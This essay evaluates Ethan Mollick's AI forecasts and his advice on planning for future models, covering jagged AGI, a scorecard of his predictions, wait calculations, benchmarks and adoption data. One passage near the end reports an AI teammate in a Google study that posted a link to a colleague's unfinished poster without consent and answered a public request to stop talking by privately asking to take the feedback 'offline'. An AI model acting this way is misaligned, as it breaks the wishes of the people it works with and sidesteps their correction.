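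The first argument was right about what the laws measure, but abilities have kept rising since, and METR's time horizons have grown faster than before. The second argument has held up better. Mollick himself wrote in March 2026 that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations." AGI could still arrive early despite slow adoption if it is defined by what a system can do, but not if it is defined by the effect the system has had on the economy.

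### Jagged AGI

In April 2025, Mollick wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI." Willison quotes him describing this as AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that people often need expertise to find out where it works. Mollick doubted that a test could settle whether AI has reached AGI. In a passage from *On Jagged AGI* quoted by lennxa, he points out that existing tests of intelligence, creativity and empathy were designed for humans, and that an AI's score can change dramatically with the wording of the questions.

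The label shifts attention from when AGI will arrive to questions people can investigate now, such as which tasks AI can do and who is able to tell. That is more useful to most readers than a forecast. But Mollick was still using the label nineteen months later for Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, so the label alone is a poor measure of AI progress.

Mollick (2026) is more exact in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November. He defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He concludes that AI has "almost" met this definition.

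Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in. He stopped before the launch, so the test covered planning the business but not running it.

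Another task was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but found none of them itself. Mollick concluded that the remaining weaknesses are more about taste and judgment than simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

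These are single demonstrations that Mollick chose and judged, so they are better evidence of what Fable can do than of how often it does it. Epoch's trial of Fable 5.2 supports the "almost." Mollick doesn't predict when "almost" will no longer apply. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last. The website for *Co-Existence* places the book in "a time before true AGI" but doesn't specify when that time ends.

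### Scoring the forecasts

Mollick's four futures range from a complete halt in AI progress to AGI. He called a halt the least likely, so a plateau at the level of GPT-4 would have counted against him. If he had treated all four as equally likely, no outcome could have proved him wrong. Some of his other statements were specific enough to check, at least in part.

| Date | Statement | Result by December 2026 |
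|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will become significantly better than GPT-4 | Right. Mollick counts 180 models better than the original GPT-4 |
| January 2024 | The pace will hold for now | Right, and too cautious. METR's horizons later grew faster |
| January 2024 | Progress will speed up for a while, then slow | The first half is right. The slowdown had no date and hasn't come |
| September 2024 | Gen3 models will arrive in 2025 or 2026 | Right on the date for GPT-5 (August 2025). Companies rarely disclose training compute, so the FLOP range is hard to check |
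| September 2024 | Development will accelerate | Right. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to the next month |
| September 2024 | Agents are just around the corner | Roughly right. Mollick dates the era of practical agents from late 2025 |
| September 2024 | Gen4 models will arrive in a couple of years | Unclear, because the label depends on undisclosed compute and cost |
| 2025–2026 | People will have to design carefully how groups of agents work together | Wrong, as Mollick admitted in October 2026 |
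| December 2025 | The labs' goal of replacing all human labor within a couple of years is "a little unrealistic" | Still open |

Mollick's record is good on the direction of AI progress but thin on its magnitude. Anyone who had extended the trend in 2024 would have made most of the same correct calls. He also uses words such as "likely" instead of probabilities, so those forecasts can't be properly scored. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is (1 − p)² when an event given probability p happens, and lower is better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, and one who said 10% scores 0.81.

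Other forecasters did give numbers, and some of them were much too cautious. In *The Next Phase of AI*, Mollick (2026) describes a group of the world's best forecasters who predicted in 2022 when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He told Knowledge at Wharton that about 2.5% of these "superforecasters" expected it by 2025. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for unofficial gold medals, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

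The medal was a smaller advance than the forecasts suggest. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Most of the progress the forecasters missed had therefore happened before the contest. Mollick's clearest miss was also an underestimate, since he expected agents to need human managers to organize them for longer than they did.

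## Planning for models that do not exist yet

In mid-2024 Mollick described "a strange blind spot" he had noticed when talking to people in industry, academia and government. Their organizations often plan a decade or more ahead and prepare for recessions, elections and natural disasters, but very few were seriously considering that AI might keep improving. He was relying on conversations rather than a survey, so we can't tell how common the blind spot was. He gave three explanations for it.

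Mollick complains that discussion of AI's future concentrates on superintelligence, which believers find too strange to plan for and skeptics dismiss as hype. If the choice is between planning for superintelligence and planning for nothing, he wrote, "nothing always wins." He still had a similar worry in November 2026, when he said that talk of extinction leaves no room to discuss jobs, schools or health care, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

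AI companies also made their products' abilities hard to find. Users had to switch on a preview feature in a menu to get Claude's artifacts, small programs that run beside the chat. ChatGPT could analyze data by writing and running code, but sometimes didn't unless the user told it to "use code." Many employees knew AI only through office assistants that did far less than a frontier model. Willison reproduces Mollick's March 2024 estimate that much less than 20% of any audience had tried a model as good as GPT-4, and that under 5% had spent the ten hours Mollick thinks people need to understand one.

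Mollick's last explanation is that people focus on what AI still gets wrong, and they can always find something because its abilities are uneven, which he calls the jagged frontier. He had shown that Claude could think up an app, build a prototype and interview him as a customer, a cycle that takes his students months. Some people replied, correctly, that a prototype isn't a product, but a planner also needed to notice how much of the work Claude had done.

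By June 2026, Mollick was warning more specifically that any AI plan from before the winter of 2025 assumed an AI that could manage about two hours of work and made frequent mistakes. Within months, one prompt could produce sixteen hours of work or more. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because sixteen hours matches METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model still fails half the time. But an eightfold change within months would upset most plans.

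### Planning for several futures

Mollick recommended scenario planning, in which an organization describes several plausible futures and works out how its strategies would do in each. He suggested using the four futures from *Co-Intelligence*, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AGI, and advised against choosing one as the official forecast.

Suppose a company is about to sign a ten-year lease on a call center with 500 desks. If AI stops improving, the company may need most of the desks for all ten years. If AI improves slowly, it might need 300 by the fifth year, and if AI improves exponentially, hardly any by the third. Even without knowing which will happen, the managers can see that a three-year lease with an option to renew is safer, provided it doesn't cost much more.

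A recent surprise in mathematics shows the risk of relying on one forecast. In the autumn of 2026, betting markets predicted that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be proved in 2035, and one leading mathematician predicted no proof before 2050. Mollick (2026) points out in *The Organizational AI Gap* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the hypothesis within weeks.

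Scenario planning takes a long time to learn, so in 2024 Mollick gave readers a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to do most of it for them. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomized experiment in which 976 managers worked on strategy with a purpose-built system of three agents, with GPT-4o, or without AI. Experienced managers did better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without doing better work. Mollick's chatbot may likewise help some managers more than others, and it could leave some worse off if it makes them too confident in their plans.

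### Start now or wait?

To decide when to begin a project, which scenario planning doesn't settle, Mollick borrowed the wait calculation from space travel. A rocket built with current technology would need 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away, but a fusion-powered ship might need fewer than fifty. Later ships would probably overtake a crew that left today.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick considers whether to start a project now or wait for better AI. He asks how long the project will realistically take, how much better AI could be by then, and how much time the better AI would save. If it would save more time than is spent waiting, waiting may be worthwhile. He also asks whether AI will be able to do the whole job before the project ends, or will change the job's purpose.

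Mollick thought two of his own projects could have waited. He and the board game designer Justin Gary had made the Breakthrough Game, which led teams through the innovation process and often gave them a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. They were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 proved better than most people at generating ideas. Mollick then built a chatbot that produces a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. The other project was Wharton Interactive, where he and a team spent nearly a decade building teaching games and toolkits for making them. Prompts can now do much of what once required that custom software.

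Neither example is clear-cut. Mollick acknowledges that he couldn't have got AI to build teaching games if he hadn't first learned to build them himself. He calls this the learning trap, in which people who wait for AI don't acquire the knowledge they will need to use it. The Breakthrough Game was also meant to teach people how to innovate, which a chatbot's list of ideas doesn't do. He also describes an incentive trap, in which people put everything off because AI may do it someday, and miss the pleasure of doing it themselves.

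A reader raises a more basic objection in a comment under the post. The first starship is overtaken because its crew can't install an engine invented after departure, but most projects can switch to a better AI model midway and keep the data, tests and understanding they have built.

A hypothetical project takes 12 months by hand, but after four months a tool arrives that would cut the whole job to five months. A team that starts immediately has done a third of the work by then, and the tool reduces the remaining two thirds to about 3.3 months.

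| Plan | Months until finished | Months of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand throughout | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for the tool | 9 | 5 |
| Start now and switch | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Wait, but the tool is four months late | 13 | 5 |
| Start now and switch, but the tool is four months late | 9.7 | 9.7 |

Starting now finishes the job sooner, as the reader suggested, and protects the team if the tool is late, but it uses more labor. If the job takes W months by hand and T months with the tool, and the tool arrives after a months, starting now finishes the job Ta/W months earlier than waiting and uses a(1 − T/W) more months of labor. Starting now is therefore better if finishing a month earlier is worth more than (W − T)/T months of labor, which is 1.4 months here. The arrival date cancels out, so it doesn't affect the choice as long as the tool arrives before the team would have finished by hand. The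 quality of the tool does affect the choice. If the tool cut the job to one month, finishing a month earlier would have to be worth more than 11 months of labor.

Waiting is therefore better when nobody needs the result soon and the staff have other useful work. It is also better when the early work won't carry over to the new tool, or when the product will be worthless once AI can make it. This assumes that the team switches to the new tool once it arrives. Zmiev (2026) writes in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* that most people in software keep their old AI workflows for months after a new model has made those workflows useless.

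### Noticing when a model is good enough

A team can't switch on time unless it notices that a new model can do the work. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, from July 2024, Mollick argued that steady improvement often has no practical effect until it crosses a threshold. Digital cameras sold to a small market until their pictures were roughly as good as a Polaroid's, then took over within a couple of years. Earlier in 2024, Mollick had asked GPT-4 to turn old printed data into a usable graph, and it had failed. When he tried again with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not expecting much, both graphs were almost perfect, and he decided to use AI for such jobs from then on.

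This is the reason for the "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do. Someone who retests the list with every release will learn within days that a model can now do a task, which a person who only remembers the earlier failure might not discover for years. In *Making AI Work*, his May 2025 guide for companies, Mollick applies the idea to whole business processes. He tells companies to build an agent system for an important process even though it will fail, then plug in each new model. When one succeeds, the company already has a working prototype.

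Testers should try a task several times with each new release, because a model's answers vary. If a model succeeds half the time, a tester who tries only once may see it fail and wrongly leave the task on the list. The chance of five failures in a row is only about 3%. Repeated attempts also help anyone who needs reliable work, since one success doesn't show that the model will succeed consistently.

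Mollick also wants companies to build their own benchmarks, since public ones mostly cover mathematics, science, reasoning and code. When OpenAI's o1 and a new Gemini model came out in the same week of December 2024, he suggested judging how seriously a firm was taking AI by whether it had assigned people to run the new models through its own benchmarks right away, and whether it had changed any plans or goals as a result.

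*Giving your AI a Job Interview* (November 2025) explains how to build such a benchmark, using OpenAI's GDPval as a template. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic projects that take people four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did the projects, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI. Even the leading models had different strengths, with ChatGPT doing better as a sales manager and Claude as a financial advisor.

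Some differences between models are in judgment rather than skill. Mollick asked several models to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each. He would have given it a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the idea far higher than others did. A company that relied on one of those models for advice would back more bad ideas, and it could not have learned this beforehand from any accuracy score.

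Testing models takes a lot of time. Each GDPval grade took an expert more than an hour. At an hour each, grading three models on 30 tasks takes 90 hours. Repeating that for every new leading model, about eight times a year at the recent pace, would take 720 hours, more than a third of one person's working year. A large company can easily spare the time, but a small one would do better with a few tasks that it knows well.

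### Hand-built processes or general agents

A company that wants AI to do more than isolated tasks also has to decide how much to build around the model. AI researchers faced a similar choice, and they often relied on hand-built knowledge, which general methods kept beating. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) attributes this reliance to researchers planning as if their computing power were fixed, although far more would become available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.

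In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (July 2025), Mollick asked whether companies were repeating the error described in the Bitter Lesson. The "garbage can" is an old theory of organizations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers come together more or less at random. He cites research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their company really worked and found whole processes whose output nobody used. One chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map. Under the usual approach to automation, the company would have to sort out these processes first. But if the Bitter Lesson applies, it could define a good sales report, train an AI to produce one, and let the AI work out how.

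Mollick compared two AI agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent. Manus's makers had written hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to make a to-do list, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by rewarding good final results. He asked both to chart the ratings of the best human and computer chess players. Manus took one rating from a speculative Reddit discussion, while ChatGPT agent found better sources. When he asked for a spreadsheet, only ChatGPT agent's worked. Mollick didn't conclude that ChatGPT agent was better overall, but he expected it to improve faster, because Manus needed more handcrafting and ChatGPT agent only needed more chips and examples. That understates Manus's prospects, because it ran on Claude and could also improve whenever Anthropic released a better model.

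Fifteen months later, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick admitted that he had made the mistake himself by expecting people to design how agents work together. In one test he asked OpenAI's Codex for ideas for his next post, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents with almost no organizing from him.

Zmiev gives evidence that hand-built instructions can do harm. The programmer Dan Luu tried 26 sets of testing instructions on agents that were writing a compression program. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and some popular sets of instructions did worse. But Zmiev also credits Claude Code, which is software built around a model, with making AI programming practical for weekend projects. A workflow can be worth building even if it doesn't last. One that takes ten working days to build and saves a day a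 week makes up for the time spent on it in ten weeks. The Bitter Lesson is a good reason to avoid workflows that would need two years to do that.

Agents are still much worse at fitting into human organizations than at organizing one another. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster that the owner didn't want anyone to see, and took minor problems to senior people. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking to take such feedback "offline." A reader of the garbage can essay, who advises nonprofits, had warned that processes that look inefficient may hold a team together. The poster incident is a small example, since the link answered the question but broke an unwritten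 rule.

### What adoption data say about the advice

If AI changes organizations slowly, a company might not need to plan for models that don't exist. Adoption has been slow. In March 2026 Mollick wrote that little had changed in most organizations, and in November he told Mills, "It's not like everything is happening immediately." He added that the chief executives he meets don't know what to do with AI. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries and found that only 23% of companies used AI agents at least moderately and 25% had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production.

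Individual workers have moved faster. In *Making AI Work*, Mollick cites a survey in which the share of American workers using AI at work rose from 30% in December 2024 to 40% in April 2025. Those workers said AI cut 90-minute tasks to 30 minutes. Yet official company chatbots typically reached only about 20% of staff, and companies reported small to moderate gains. Mollick thinks many workers hide their AI use because they fear punishment, layoffs or more work. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, which would explain part of the gap.

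By November 2026, executives were telling Mollick that a few teams of two or three people in almost every company had become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. They reported infighting and strain but no company-wide boom. The teams' small size partly explains the lack of a boom. A three-person team that becomes ten times more productive adds the output of 27 people, or about 0.3% in a company of 10,000. A hundredfold gain adds only 3%. The tenfold and hundredfold figures are executives' impressions of their most successful teams, so the typical gain is surely smaller.

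Three people at StrongDM, a security software company, built a "Software Factory" in which AI writes and tests all the code and humans may not write or review any of it. According to Mollick, each engineer is expected to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI, or about $250,000 over 250 working days. He gives no figure for what the company got in return. Mannix (2026), in *AI Adoption is an Org Design Problem*, finds more horror stories than successes. Meta reversed course on a leaderboard for employees' AI use. The news site 404 Media revealed an internal dispute at the privacy company Proton, whose head harshly dismissed an employee's suggestion to keep some security testing manual. Mannix also notes that the public enjoys stories of AI going wrong, so failures probably get disproportionate attention.

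None of these figures measures how many firms revise their plans when a better model appears, which is what Mollick's advice is about. He has called for deeper reporting on what is happening inside companies.

Forecasting matters more for a company that adopts slowly, even though being late hurts it less when its competitors are slow too. A firm that can change its processes in a month can respond to each new model as it comes out, but one that needs two years will be using its new processes with the models of two years from now, whether or not it planned for them. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 4.6 months, those models would handle tasks 37 times as long as today's models can.

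### Planning without trusting the vendors

The companies that promise better models also sell them, so a plan that counts on those models may mean taking a vendor's word. In January 2024 One Useful Thing reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apparently advised entrepreneurs not to build around GPT-4's limitations, because GPT-5 would fix most of them. GPT-5 came out nineteen months later. A start-up that had postponed its product until then might well have run out of money. One that had only avoided expensive patches for GPT-4's weaknesses would have done better, because OpenAI and its competitors released several stronger models in the meantime.

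Mollick replies that organizations have to plan even if the promises are false. He wrote in 2024 that AI could bring years of disruption without further advances, because companies had barely begun to use the models they had. The adoption data support him. But this is an argument for planning around AI in general, and it slightly weakens the case for planning around better AI. If a company needs years to put current models to use, it could reasonably concentrate on them and ignore the next release.

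Evidence that models are improving comes from independent measurements by METR and Epoch AI as well as from vendors, and a company can check it against its own tasks. That evidence justifies using short contracts and systems that can switch suppliers to leave room for stronger models, but not paying for abilities that no one has yet demonstrated. The same precautions help when a model becomes unavailable, as Fable did for nineteen days in June 2026.
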